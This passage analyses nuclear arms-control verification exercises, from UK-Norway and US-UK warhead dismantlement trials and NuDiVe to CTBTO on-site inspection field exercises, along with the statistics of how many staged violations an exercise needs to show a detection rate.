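The two countries then adapted the barrier to real plutonium. Plutonium for weapons contains a high proportion of plutonium-239 and relatively little plutonium-240. The new version checked whether the ratio between them exceeded an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio.

In autumn 2012, the UK and Norway tested their information barrier on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 they tested the barrier on internationally recognized standard samples. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the results let them estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory. Interpreting a result from an unknown object in a working plant was still a problem. The two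 governments described the barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

### December 2010: a host that put security first

The third exercise took place at an AWE site in Britain. This time Britain played Torland and Norway played Luvania. The planners thought the Norwegian site had been too relaxed to show how security rules affect an inspection. They told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. The hosts also had to act as if they had never dealt with inspectors before.

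The Norwegian team included people with experience in chemical weapons inspections and nuclear safeguards. On the first day they asked for drawings of the buildings, details of the transport between them and permission to confirm the site's location by satellite navigation. They also wanted to see all ten Odin bombs. The hosts withheld the maps, the transport details and the container design, and did not allow satellite readings.

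The hosts offered two visits to the storage building, each limited to four inspectors and 75 minutes. They cited explosives and radiation safety, but they also wanted small, short visits because these were easier to control. The two sides had not agreed on what "the facility" meant. The inspectors assumed the 75 minutes applied to the room with the container, while the hosts included the area where visitors changed into protective clothing. Changing took up a significant part of each visit.

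Inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways and could not approach the walls. Only one was allowed to go up to the container. The team could not tell whether the building had a hidden route for removing material, and left with little confidence in what it had learned.

In the exercise, the hosts supplied all the equipment, so the inspectors worried that the seals might be rigged. To address this, the hosts put out a selection of seals, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set away to dismantle and analyze, and the hosts carried the other into the building in a clear plastic bag so the inspectors could keep it in view. This was a useful check because, if the hosts had rigged many of the seals, the sample would probably have contained a rigged one. But both sides lost sight of the second set at times, and a host could have swapped the seals then.

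Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a cooperative host could raise confidence in an inspection. Comparing the 2009 and 2010 exercises supports this only weakly, because the planners changed the country, the players and the task as well as the hosts' instructions, and the inspectors had two days in 2010 instead of most of a week. The 2010 inspectors also had less evidence, so their lower confidence was reasonable whatever they thought of their hosts.

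More troublingly, one team of inspectors left with high confidence and the other with low, although the accounts of both exercises describe a host that was complying. A cheating host could have acted as friendly as the 2009 host did.

### Experiments on trust

The two governments wanted to know what "high confidence" meant, how much was enough, and how inspectors gained or lost it. From 2013 they worked with King's College London on a series of role-playing exercises with students, held in Norway. By April 2015 they had run six, with participants from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

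The researchers at King's distinguished between confidence and trust. Confidence was what a player knew to be true from evidence, and trust was what a player believed about the other side's motives. An inspector might think a host honest but have no way to detect cheating, or distrust the host but be sure of catching it if it cheated.

The students attended lectures on warhead verification and then a briefing on the treaty, the inspection procedures and the rules for access. Settling these in advance removed much of the bargaining that had filled the earlier exercises, so that differences between runs would be easier to interpret. The researchers controlled the technical information available to the inspectors, which should affect confidence, and human factors that should affect trust. They used questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and feedback collected during play to observe how each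 influenced the inspectors' overall assessment.

This design can test whether inspectors let a host's friendliness partly substitute for evidence, a question the 2009 and 2010 exercises left open. They do so if inspectors who receive weak evidence from a friendly host are more willing to confirm compliance than those who receive strong evidence from an unfriendly one. But six runs are very few for this test. If each run produces one team verdict, and the researchers vary both evidence and friendliness between high and low, each of the four combinations gets only one or two verdicts. Individual questionnaires provide more data, but players on the same team influence one another's answers.

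The researchers were still analyzing the data when the governments reported in 2015. The governments had already concluded from their own earlier exercises that familiarity could lead one side to mistake trust in the other for confidence in the process. In 2009, they had noticed the two teams becoming friendlier as the work progressed. They also found that contradictory or ambiguous information from a host lowered inspectors' confidence, although much of the ambiguity in 2010 came from poorly defined terms.

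### Avalonia and Tachonia

Britain and the United States could make their exercises more realistic because a 1958 agreement lets them share nuclear weapons secrets. If an inspection technique revealed a secret, it would stay between the two governments. They began collaborating on verification in 2000 and had held three exercises at operating weapons plants by 2008.

The plants in the first two exercises handled inspectors' questions differently. At Burghfield, in England, in 2002, the hosts briefed selected staff and let them talk to the American visitors within limits. The visitors asked searching questions but, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration, learned nothing sensitive. At Pantex, in Texas, in 2006, staff gave scripted answers that security officials could review in advance. The British visitors initially wondered whether the people reading the scripts really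 worked there. The scripts protected secrets but weakened one of the visitors' few ways of judging whether the plant was genuine.

The largest exercise ran from July 2010 to December 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how Avalonia, played by Britain, and Tachonia, played by the United States, negotiated a way to check each other's reductions. They agreed first on measuring instruments, seals and cameras, then on detailed procedures for using them. In November 2011, American inspectors monitored the dismantlement of a mock Avalonian warhead at Burghfield. The detailed mock-up contained real nuclear material and simulated explosives, which made it a much closer substitute than the cobalt-60 used in Norway.

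*The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (2014) describes the controlled boundary that the teams built around the dismantlement work. Cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors at the entrances had to show that nobody had removed or replaced nuclear material. Inspectors could then concentrate on one space inside a large, busy plant.

#### The dispute over equipment

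The teams disagreed about who should check the equipment. The host has to make sure that a device is safe near explosives and does not secretly record anything, while the inspectors have to make sure that its readings are genuine. Each side wants to examine the device last, because the other could have altered it while alone with it.

The inspectors thought the second check was theirs alone to run, and did not expect to explain why they tested a device in a certain way or rejected one. The hosts expected an equal say, because a mistake by the inspectors could make an honest country appear to have broken the treaty. Hauck and Russell, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, report that the inspectors found the hosts' questions "intrusive and controlling". When they refused to answer, the hosts became less confident that the inspectors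 sincerely wanted to cooperate.

The dispute damaged the hosts' confidence and the inspectors' patience, even though the players came from close allies that had worked together for a decade. Both teams had sensible reasons for their actions, but the hosts would have asked the same questions if they had been trying to learn how to fool the equipment. The negotiators could have prevented much of the trouble by writing down in advance who would test each device and what reasons each side had to give the other.

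The National Nuclear Security Administration's account of the exercise mentions no staged cheating. The same program had come closer to a blind test in June 2005, when British and American specialists measured a series of objects at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. For each object, they decided whether the measurements agreed with a declaration of the kind a host might make, contradicted it or were inconclusive. The organizers revealed what the objects were only after the specialists had decided.

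This test could show whether the instruments led experts to the right answer, which the 2011 role-play could not. However, the specialists reached their verdicts as a group after extensive discussion, so the test did not measure how an ordinary inspection team would perform. It also had no host trying to limit their access or distract them.

### From two countries to many

Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States formed a partnership called the Quad in 2015. In October 2017 they held an exercise called Letterpress at RAF Honington, an air force station in eastern England. Two states with nuclear weapons and two without took part in the same simulated inspection.

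A larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), also developed inspection procedures. In its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, participants concluded that monitoring by many countries should be possible, although tough challenges remained. France and Germany then organized the NuDiVe exercises to try some of these procedures in a laboratory in Jülich, Germany.

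The first was in September 2019. Some 30 experts from 13 countries took part, according to the Global Partnership, an international program against weapons of mass destruction. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Nuclear Disarmament* (2019) describes a simulated warhead and conditions "as realistic as possible". Radioactive sources again stood in for the nuclear material. The evaluators found that the inspectors spent a lot of effort on seals and could have saved some of it by concentrating on the most serious risks.

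The second exercise, in April 2022, added more advanced equipment. A Japanese gamma camera imaged the radiation in the room. An American device called TRIS compared the radiation from a container with a stored template from a warhead of the same type. The inspectors also had an electronic seal for the container that would hold the nuclear material after dismantlement.

#### An exercise short of preparation

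The pandemic had forced repeated changes to the teams and prevented them from training together. Four of the six inspectors and two of the four hosts who answered the surveys before the exercise said they had little or no experience of verification. TRIS arrived with so many loose screws that its operators had to put it back together, and there was no time for a dry run.

The organizers had written long procedures and a shorter checklist, assuming that the players would know the procedures and use the checklist as a reminder, but most players did not know the procedures well enough. In some places the two documents gave different numbers of people for the same task, which led to arguments. The hosts at first allowed only one inspector for certain tasks. The inspectors were overheating in protective suits and wanted a second person for safety and as another witness in case of a dispute. The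 teams eventually agreed on a "floating" inspector who could watch but not take part in the checks.

Nobody had told the inspectors in the NuDiVe 2022 exercise how large the nuclear material was, so they could not tell which openings it would fit through and sealed many features that probably did not matter. The evaluators noted in their report, included in the University of Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, that the inspectors needed to know whether the object could fit into an air hose.

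#### The container in the equipment room

The decisive mistake came on the third day of the inspection, after the simulated dismantlement. The container with the nuclear material had to be sealed electronically in the dismantlement room. One of the hosts believed the only laptop that could operate the seal was in the equipment room, connected to the cameras, so he proposed moving the container there. The inspector present agreed without asking his team leader.

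No one had swept the equipment room for radiation or sealed its possible exits, because no nuclear material was supposed to enter it. The inspectors reconstructed the next events from camera footage:

1. The unsealed container stood at the back of the room while the inspector and several hosts talked in the corridor.
2. A host came in alone, searched through a box and left.
3. The inspector returned to apply the seal. While he was busy, the same host leaned over the container.
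4. A second inspector arrived, sent the extra hosts out and replaced the first inspector with a fresh colleague.
5. The only camera with a view of the container went blank for about 20 minutes.

The laptop then failed to confirm that the seal was working. The hosts fetched a second laptop, which the inspectors had not checked either. The evaluators warned that the first laptop could have planted malicious software in the seal and that the second might have repeated a false result.

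The two teams disagreed about whether anyone could have diverted the material. The hosts argued that nobody could have, because one or two inspectors had always been within sight of the container. The inspectors replied that their colleague had lost sight of it and that the room might have had a hidden opening. The host who leaned over might have moved something onto the cart. TRIS had measured the container and the cart together, so it could not show whether some of the material was on the cart. Measuring the container on a different cart would have helped, but it had left the building before the inspectors asked for this.

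The inspectors reported that they could not rule out a diversion. The hosts were surprised, and the organizers were concerned and disappointed. Neither team's report nor the evaluators' mentions a staged diversion, so the hosts were apparently honest. The inspectors were right not to clear them on the evidence they had, but under a real treaty that decision could have started a serious dispute over a laptop.

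The evaluators also pointed out that the inspectors had not kept TRIS itself under continuous control. A host that tampered with the device or its template could present fakes at every later inspection and pass each time. The evaluators considered this risk far more serious than the loss of material from one warhead.

The organizers' public claims were more optimistic than the inspectors' verdict. ZNF, the University of Hamburg's center for science and peace research, helped organize both exercises. It wrote in its annual report for 2021 that NuDiVe had shown that inspectors could verify a dismantlement while protecting secrets. The 2022 inspection is poor support for that claim, because the inspectors did not verify the dismantlement. The evaluators more accurately called the basic approach sound but in need of much more work.

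### Does cooperative role-play say anything about cheating?

Critics can fairly object that friendly exercises reveal little about a determined cheater. The three best-documented inspections illustrate the problem:

| Exercise | Hosts' behavior | Main weakness | Inspectors' verdict | Staged cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, June 2009 | Very cooperative | Peeling seals, tools that could not be sealed | High confidence in the chain of custody | None |
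| Britain, December 2010 | Security first | Too little access to look for hidden routes | Low confidence | None reported |
| Jülich, April 2022 | Cooperative but disorganized | Unsealed container in an unchecked room | Could not rule out diversion | None reported |

The verdicts differ widely even though, as far as the reports show, all three hosts were complying. The verdicts depend on how much the inspectors saw, how well the procedures worked and how strict the inspectors were, rather than on whether the host was honest.

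In its 2010 report, the UK-Norway Initiative said that the host had chances to divert material during the monitoring visit, but that a real host might not have taken the risk because those chances were unpredictable and unlikely to recur. This is plausible for an opportunist, but a government planning to cheat would have more control, because it chooses the rooms, the staff and often the equipment. For example, it could arrange for a computer to be in the wrong place and rehearse what to do next.

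The players also rarely tested whether the equipment had been tampered with. In 2009 they only pretended to check the hosts' instruments, although Field Test 34 had shown how easily a host could fool inspectors with doctored ones. Most participants were officials and scientists who wanted the idea to succeed. When Britain and Norway discussed their work with 13 other countries in 2011, delegates said that players from different cultures and backgrounds might produce different results.

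The argument for role-play is that it reveals faults a technical test would miss. A laboratory test could have shown that the electronic seal worked, but not that the teams would have no approved laptop in the right room to operate it, or that British and American colleagues would offend each other over who tested a camera. Such problems can make a treaty fail even if every party is honest.

Each of these faults also gives a dishonest host an opportunity to cheat. The host could, for example, use the confusion over laptops as an excuse to move the container. Departures from procedure were so common at Jülich that one more did not stand out. If the procedure names the room, the equipment and the people who must approve any change, inspectors can treat a departure as a warning sign.

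The defense justifies holding cooperative exercises, especially early on, when the procedures still fail even if no one cheats, but it does not justify treating a successful one as evidence that inspectors would detect a violation. To test that, the organizers at Jülich could have secretly told one host to take something from the container in some runs and to do nothing wrong in others. The inspectors would then have had to distinguish theft from innocent confusion over a laptop.

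## Full-scale field exercises for the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions and lets its members send inspectors to a place where they suspect one. It has not entered into force, so no real inspection has taken place. The CTBTO has rehearsed complete inspections in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. In Jordan, the inspectors found strong evidence of a simulated explosion, although the control team had put some of that evidence into the inspectors' samples.

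### What a test-ban inspection is for

Monitoring stations around the world record tremors and underwater and airborne sound, and they check the air for radioactive particles and gases. Their data can locate a suspicious event but leave doubt about whether it was a nuclear explosion. According to Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*, any member may then request an inspection of the area, which at least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's Executive Council must approve within 96 hours. Up to 40 inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometers, about a fifth of the area of Exercise First Look.

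According to *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015), an observer's account of the Jordan exercise, an initial search may last 25 days and the whole inspection 130. The inspectors report facts, and the member states decide whether those facts amount to a violation.

Evidence of an underground nuclear explosion fades quickly. Aftershocks from the collapsing cavity become rare within days. The explosion also produces radioactive gases that decay. After 30 days, only about 2 percent of the xenon-133 remains (half-life 5.24 days), along with about 55 percent of the argon-37 (half-life 35 days). A host that has violated the ban therefore benefits from any delay to the inspection. A deep explosion may also release no gas, so inspectors who find none cannot rule out an explosion.

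Inspectors start with methods that cover large areas, such as flights and aftershock sensors. They then pick a few places about the size of a soccer field, each less than a hundred-thousandth of the full area, and examine them with slower and more intrusive methods. As a last resort, they can drill into the suspected cavity for radioactive debris, which would prove that a nuclear explosion took place. Drilling a hole costs several million dollars, and neither of the first two exercises included it.

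Arms Control Today and Mackby give these figures for the two exercises:

| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection area | 1,000 km² of steppe | 1,000 km² beside the Dead Sea |
| Length of the inspection | 23 days | 30 days |
| Inspectors | 40 | 40 |
| Equipment | 50 tonnes | 150 tonnes |
| Techniques used, out of 17 in the treaty | 10 | 15 |
| Cost | About $7 million, plus donated equipment | About $20 million, including donations |

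### Kazakhstan: a host with a different secret

The 2008 exercise took place at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had conducted 456 nuclear tests. About 30 boreholes from real underground tests lay inside the inspection area. The fictional host, Arcania, blamed an earthquake for the tremor that had prompted the inspection. In the secret scenario this was true, but Arcania had been preparing a nuclear test when the earthquake struck. An orange trailer was meant to hold the instruments for the test, and a tent covered the test's borehole.

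The scenario's designers had placed about a dozen suspicious features in the area, and the inspectors identified most of them. They noticed trucks near a borehole with no construction under way, a patch of scraped ground, and a new-looking concrete platform over another borehole. But they could not tell whether these clues formed a pattern, and their seismic survey did not show where the tremor had started, so they refused to rule out parts of the area in their report on the initial search.

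The rules allowed the hosts to obstruct the inspectors. John Walker, the British official who had summarized the lessons of the chemical weapons trials, led the host team. For two weeks he kept the inspectors out of one area, citing unexploded ammunition. He then opened it but declared a restricted site two kilometers square inside it, as the treaty permits. He also limited movement around the site. Wang Jun, who led the inspectors, said these extra limits broke the treaty. When Walker told him to take it or leave it, Wang announced that his team would pack up. The two sides eventually agreed on an additional flight over the site with radiation detectors.

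On the second-to-last day of inspection activities, Walker let Wang see the trailer and tent from a distance. Wang asked for a soil sample, and Walker dug it up himself and handed it over. A sample collected by the host is weak evidence because the host chooses where to dig.

Wang later called the scenario "very dubious", because the treaty does not ban preparations for a test and his team had instructions to look for signs of an explosion. Walker replied that a real inspection might have nothing to find, and that false leads were legitimate. Walker has the better argument, because inspectors who only rehearse violations never show how they would treat a state that has complied. Still, the exercise was a poor test of that too. The inspectors correctly found no proof of a recent explosion, but with their equipment they might well have reported the same after a well-contained one.

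### What the 2008 evaluation found

Wang was confident in the equipment and told Arms Control Today that if relevant radioactive materials had been present, "we would have found them". The exercise could not show this because the Kazakh hosts did not allow soil sampling for analysis or the analysis of air samples, and the control team made up the laboratory results instead.

*Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16* (Sweeney, 2009) records the conclusions of specialists who reviewed the exercise the following May. One estimated that the system for measuring radioactive materials was only 10 to 15 percent developed. The inspectors had no working method for analyzing xenon or argon in the field. Some hand-held detectors misidentified materials because of their information barriers.

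The aftershock sensors did better, partly by luck. On 10 and 11 September, they detected and located several small conventional explosions, each equivalent to some kilograms of dynamite, that local people had apparently set off at the edge of the area. The control team had not arranged these explosions, so it could not have made them easy to detect. But this also meant that nobody knew how many there had been, so a detection rate cannot be calculated.

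The evaluators collected more than 800 lessons. CTBTO staff rated each technology from 0 (not started) to 5 (fully integrated). The aftershock system scored highest, at 3, and several technologies scored 0. The logistics staff reported that they could not yet support an inspection anywhere in the world within the treaty's deadlines. The external evaluators wrote in their summary that "testing before development does not work", and they recommended tabletop games and small field tests of single techniques before another large exercise.

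### Jordan: the quarry and the locked door

In the 2014 scenario, a magnitude 4 tremor struck the fictional state of Maridia on 28 October, and stations then detected xenon-133. Maridia attributed the tremor to an earthquake and the xenon to a plant that made medical isotopes, and either explanation could have been true. Specialists from seven countries, several with long experience of nuclear testing, wrote the scenario, and only the control team knew it.

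The inspectors flew over the whole area, studied satellite images and marked 29 places of interest by 20 November. They soon concentrated on two. At one, a short dirt road ended at a locked door in a hillside, which suggested a tunnel. They pumped air from behind the door for analysis and measured gravity above it to look for a hollow. While an inspector was wiping a pipe for traces, its cap came off. The hosts threatened to bar the team from the site because he had not asked permission.

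The other place was an old quarry. Its buildings were cracked, a pipe with wires stuck out of the ground, and somebody had recently plowed the land beside it. Satellite images showed that the road had been improved since September. As soon as the inspectors took an interest, Maridia declared part of the quarry restricted. It also delayed the machines the inspectors wanted for drawing gas from up to five meters underground. The machines arrived on 26 November, 29 days after the supposed explosion.

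The gas samples from the quarry contained argon-37 and two radioactive forms of xenon. An expert told Mackby that these levels could count as strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. Limestone can account for some argon-37, but Maridia had trouble explaining the xenon. The inspectors presented their findings on 6 December without a verdict, as the treaty requires. Their evidence pointed to the right answer, since *Radionuclide observables during the Integrated Field Exercise of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a later study of the measurements, describes the simulated event as an underground explosion of 0.5 to 2 kilotons.

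In both exercises, the hosts restricted access to the place where they were hiding something. The chief inspector in Jordan noticed that Maridia wanted his team to leave, and took this as a reason to use the more intrusive techniques. Both times, the obstruction helped inspectors find something hidden, but it did not show whether the host had exploded a bomb. A real violator could also restrict access to several places where it had hidden nothing, to use up the inspectors' time.

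#### What the inspectors missed

Experts who watched the exercise told Mackby that some inspectors had overlooked obvious signs and that the team had underestimated travel times. The team took longer than expected to find iodine-131, another product of nuclear explosions, at the quarry. A high-resolution camera failed on the first flight, and some radiation detectors malfunctioned. The experts thought the CTBTO should have run the equipment more often while it was in storage in Vienna.

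They also thought the team should have taken more samples, but the field laboratory analyzed only three to five a day. Analyzing one sample from each of the 29 places would have taken six to ten days, longer than the half-life of xenon-133. More sampling would have helped only if the inspectors had chosen the places well or the laboratory had worked faster.

### Simulating a nuclear explosion

Malcolm Coxhead, who led the drafting of the inspectors' manual, described the exercise designers' problem in 2008: "we can't let one off for real!" The control team therefore has to supply substitutes for the traces a nuclear explosion would have left, and each substitute tests a different part of the inspectors' work.

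Solid objects are the simplest. For the exercise in Jordan, the designers buried pipes and borehole casings that instruments could detect (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016, *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques*). An inspector has to bring the right instrument to the right place and interpret a real signal, so finding an object is good evidence that the method works on that kind of object. The designers also detonated three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals.

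Radioactive traces are harder to simulate. According to *Development and Implementation of Simulated Radionuclide Debris* (Bowyer, 2015), the most realistic method might have been to make the materials in a reactor and spread them on and under the ground. The designers instead chose a safe and cheaper method, using sealed radioactive sources and contained gases. After the inspectors collected their samples, the control team injected radioactive gas into some of them before the laboratory analysis.

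In a real inspection, gas has to seep up through the rock, the inspectors have to sample the right spot while enough gas remains, and the laboratory has to detect it. An injected sample tests only the last step. Suppose, for illustration, that gas reaches the surface after half of all hidden explosions, that inspectors sample a productive spot in 40 percent of those cases, and that the laboratory detects the gas in 95 percent of those samples. The overall chance of detection is 19 percent, but an exercise with injected samples would measure only the 95 percent. That figure also depends on how much gas the control team injects, because a larger dose is easier to detect.

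The invented laboratory results used in 2008 tested even less, because no instrument had to detect anything. They tested only whether the inspectors could follow the procedure and interpret the results they were given. The control team also had trouble making the invented results consistent with real readings from the site, which still had radioactive contamination.

At the 2009 workshop, a specialist named Dougan proposed simulating sources electronically, using a chip in the detector to add false readings to the real ones. If the readings depended on the inspector's position, this method would test the search as well as the interpretation, because an inspector who never walked past the right spot would see nothing unusual. It would not reproduce how gas moves through rock, which researchers have to study separately with models and data from past nuclear tests.

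#### Help from the control team

The control team can also influence where the inspectors look. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, a poster by CTBTO staff members Summers and Bramnik, describes planned interventions to "expedite, disturb or otherwise steer" the inspectors so that the exercise meets its objectives. In Jordan, too, the control team intervened to keep the inspection within the scenario. If the inspectors had spent five weeks in the wrong valley, much of the equipment would have gone unused. But if the control team nudges the inspectors toward a site, their finding it is weak evidence of their ability to search.

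The choice of site favored the inspectors as well. Ward Hawkins, who led the scenario group for the Jordan exercise, told Mackby that his group had considered 150 locations to find the best place to test the 15 techniques. A state planning a secret explosion would look for a place where those techniques work badly. Hawkins expected the exercise to demonstrate that inspectors could catch a violator, but it showed only that they could recognize planted evidence at a site chosen to suit their methods.

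### From Sri Lanka to Namibia

The third exercise was supposed to take place in Sri Lanka in 2025. The CTBTO announced in *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025* that it had approved the country as host. Officials were still planning for the exercise that January, and Sri Lanka's Ministry of Defence predicted in *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise* (2025) that it would bring in more than 10 million euros in revenue.

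The Sri Lankan exercise never happened. In November 2025, the CTBTO (2025) confirmed that Namibia would host the next exercise in 2026. In its annual report for 2025, the CTBTO (2026) calls the Namibian exercise the first since 2014.

The organization scheduled the Namibian exercise for 10 October to 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that it involved about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment and was based in the coastal town of Swakopmund. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that by mid-October inspectors were searching about 900 square kilometers for planted sites. The N$150 million in the headline is roughly 9 million US dollars. No findings were public by early December. Reviews of the earlier exercises continued well into the following year.

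### Did the inspections improve?

Summers and Bramnik compare the techniques that inspectors used in the first two exercises with those available for the third:

| Technique | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Available for Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring radioactive xenon | Not used | Full or partial use | Yes |
| Measuring argon-37 | Demonstration only | Full or partial use | Off-site analysis only; field method in development |
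| Gamma radiation surveys | Limited use | Full use | Yes |
| Multispectral imaging, including infrared | Not used | At least partial use | Yes |
| Mapping gravity | Not used | Full use | Yes |
| Drilling | Not used | Not used | Concept only |

The biggest change between 2008 and 2014 was that inspectors could measure the gases that best distinguish a nuclear explosion from an earthquake. This followed from the 2008 evaluation, which had made gas measurement a priority. The CTBTO also redesigned how inspectors handled data, and it tested the separate phases of an inspection in smaller exercises in 2012 and 2013. Some participants found the Jordan scenario more believable than the one in Kazakhstan.

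The table measures equipment rather than skill, and its 2014 column may partly reflect plans, since the poster lists 50 aftershock stations for Jordan while Mackby mentions 18. The argon entry also shows a loss. Inspectors in Jordan had the world's only portable argon laboratory, but twelve years later the CTBTO could offer only off-site analysis. It had relied on member states for the argon measurements in Jordan, and equipment borrowed for one exercise may not be available for the next.

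Walker, who had led the hosts in Kazakhstan, headed the evaluation team in Jordan. His preliminary judgment, in CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, was that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and clearly improved on 2008. The records of equipment and procedures support this judgment, but they do not show that inspectors had become better at catching violators, because the terrain, players and scenario had all changed, and only the second scenario included an explosion. The inspectors' findings were consistent with the truth in both exercises, but coin-toss guesses would also have been right both times with a probability of one in four.

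### Was it worth the money?

The CTBTO's secretariat paid about half of the $20 million cost of the Jordan exercise, and the European Union and ten countries contributed the rest in money, equipment and services. Cheaper tests could have found some of the problems that the full-scale exercises exposed. Technicians could have found the faulty camera and detectors by switching them on in Vienna. In Kazakhstan, modern generators repeatedly failed on impure local diesel and cut off the camp's electricity. A short trial with the same fuel would probably have revealed the problem.

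Other problems appear only when all parts of an inspection run at once. The slow laboratory mattered in Jordan because inspectors were marking new sites at the same time, the hosts were delaying the machines, and the xenon would have been decaying. The treaty also calls up its inspection team from a list of trained people, most of whom will never carry out a real inspection. Only a full exercise lets them practice the whole job under time pressure. These are good reasons to hold one every few years, and the twelve-year gap before Namibia was probably too long to keep a team in practice.

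The CTBTO has also held smaller exercises between full-scale ones, including one in Hungary in 2024 with an inspection area of 382 square kilometers, as Scoop reported. Small tests are also the affordable way to measure detection. At the cost of the Jordan exercise, ten full inspections would cost $200 million and yield ten results. For a small fraction of that, the control team could send the field laboratory 100 coded gas samples, some with xenon at realistic levels and some without, to measure its detection and false alarm rates.

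## What an exercise can and cannot show

An exercise produces a few results under conditions its organizers chose. To learn much about real inspections from those results, the organizers need to stage enough violations to rule out luck, and they need players who behave roughly as real inspectors and cheaters would. Most exercises have fallen short on both.

### How many catches are enough?

If inspectors have a true detection rate of p and the cases are independent, the chance that they catch all n violations staged by a red team is pⁿ. When they do catch all n, statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p for which pⁿ is below 5 percent. The smallest value left is 0.05^(1/n), which is the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the detection rate.

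| Staged violations, all caught | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The French inspectors who found the one diversion staged for them in 1989 showed only that their detection rate was probably above 5 percent. To support a claim that the rate is above 80 percent, inspectors would have to find 14 staged diversions in a row, and for 95 percent they would have to find 59. If they missed one, they would need 22 and 93 trials in total, respectively.

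The formula also applies when inspectors catch none of n evasions, and the upper bound on their detection rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The scientists at Oak Ridge who missed all 12 evasions in 1967 could have had a true detection rate of up to 22 percent.

False alarm rates should be tested the same way. A team that clears 14 honest hosts in a row has shown that its false alarm rate is probably below about 20 percent. Under a treaty with 200 routine inspections a year, that could still mean nearly 40 false accusations. Organizers need at least 28 cases, 14 of each kind, to support even these modest claims about both rates.

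All of this assumes that the cases are separate tests. A team that catches the same trick 14 times has shown only that it can catch that trick. Averages can mislead for a similar reason. If inspectors catch all ten evasions of one type and none of ten of another, their average is 50 percent, but a government that had rehearsed both would use only the second, which the inspectors never caught. Organizers should therefore report each type of evasion separately and apply the requirement of 14 catches to each.

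### Cheating more than once

A host that cheats repeatedly risks detection each time. If inspectors detect each evasion with probability p, independently of the others, they detect at least one of n evasions with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Inspectors in the 1967 laboratories detected 7 of 187 evasions, or 3.7 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one detection is 32 percent after 10 evasions. It passes 50 percent at the 19th evasion and 90 percent at the 61st.

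The formula fails when several detections have the same cause, as three of the seven did, so these odds may not support the official view that a 4 percent detection rate was a serious risk for the host. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explains that plant staff had added iron to three samples, because iron looks like uranium in one of the chemical tests. They had also altered an instrument to understate the iron in them. The instrument malfunctioned and exposed all three evasions, because its readings were so low that the inspectors should not have been able to see any iron, but they had seen some.

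As an extreme case, suppose a host carries out 19 evasions with one doctored instrument that has a 4 percent chance of being faulty. If it is faulty, the inspectors catch all 19 evasions, and otherwise they catch none. Over many such campaigns they would detect 4 percent of evasions, about the same as in 1967. But they would have only a 4 percent chance of exposing the host in any one campaign, compared with about 54 percent if the evasions were independent.

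The real data lie between these extremes. Without the four detections that came from the faulty instrument and a technician's careless remark, the rate falls to 1.6 percent, and it would take 43 evasions for exposure to become more likely than not.

### Searching for something rare

Inspectors in an exercise usually expect cheating, because exercises contain a lot of it. In the 1967 exercise, the officers had to state whether the host had cheated in the laboratory, and it had cheated in 37 percent of the steps. Under a working treaty, most routine visits are probably to honest hosts, and an inspector could spend a career without seeing a violation.

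People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew attention to it in 2005. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, the share of missed targets rose from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else.

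Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before they reported one. They found no reliable evidence that rarity made people worse at telling a target from a harmless object. The average shift in how much evidence people demanded was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, which may mean that some weaker results went unpublished. Raising the neutron threshold at Menzingen would have had a similar effect, with fewer false alarms but more misses.

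#### The same cancers, seen twice

Breast cancer screening has provided an unusually direct comparison between a test and real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 sets of breast X-rays into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. Half of the sets showed cancer, but the researchers added them slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all the cases the radiologists saw did. None of the radiologists reported noticing that a planted case was out of place.

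They missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12 percent of the cancers on average. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the session, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

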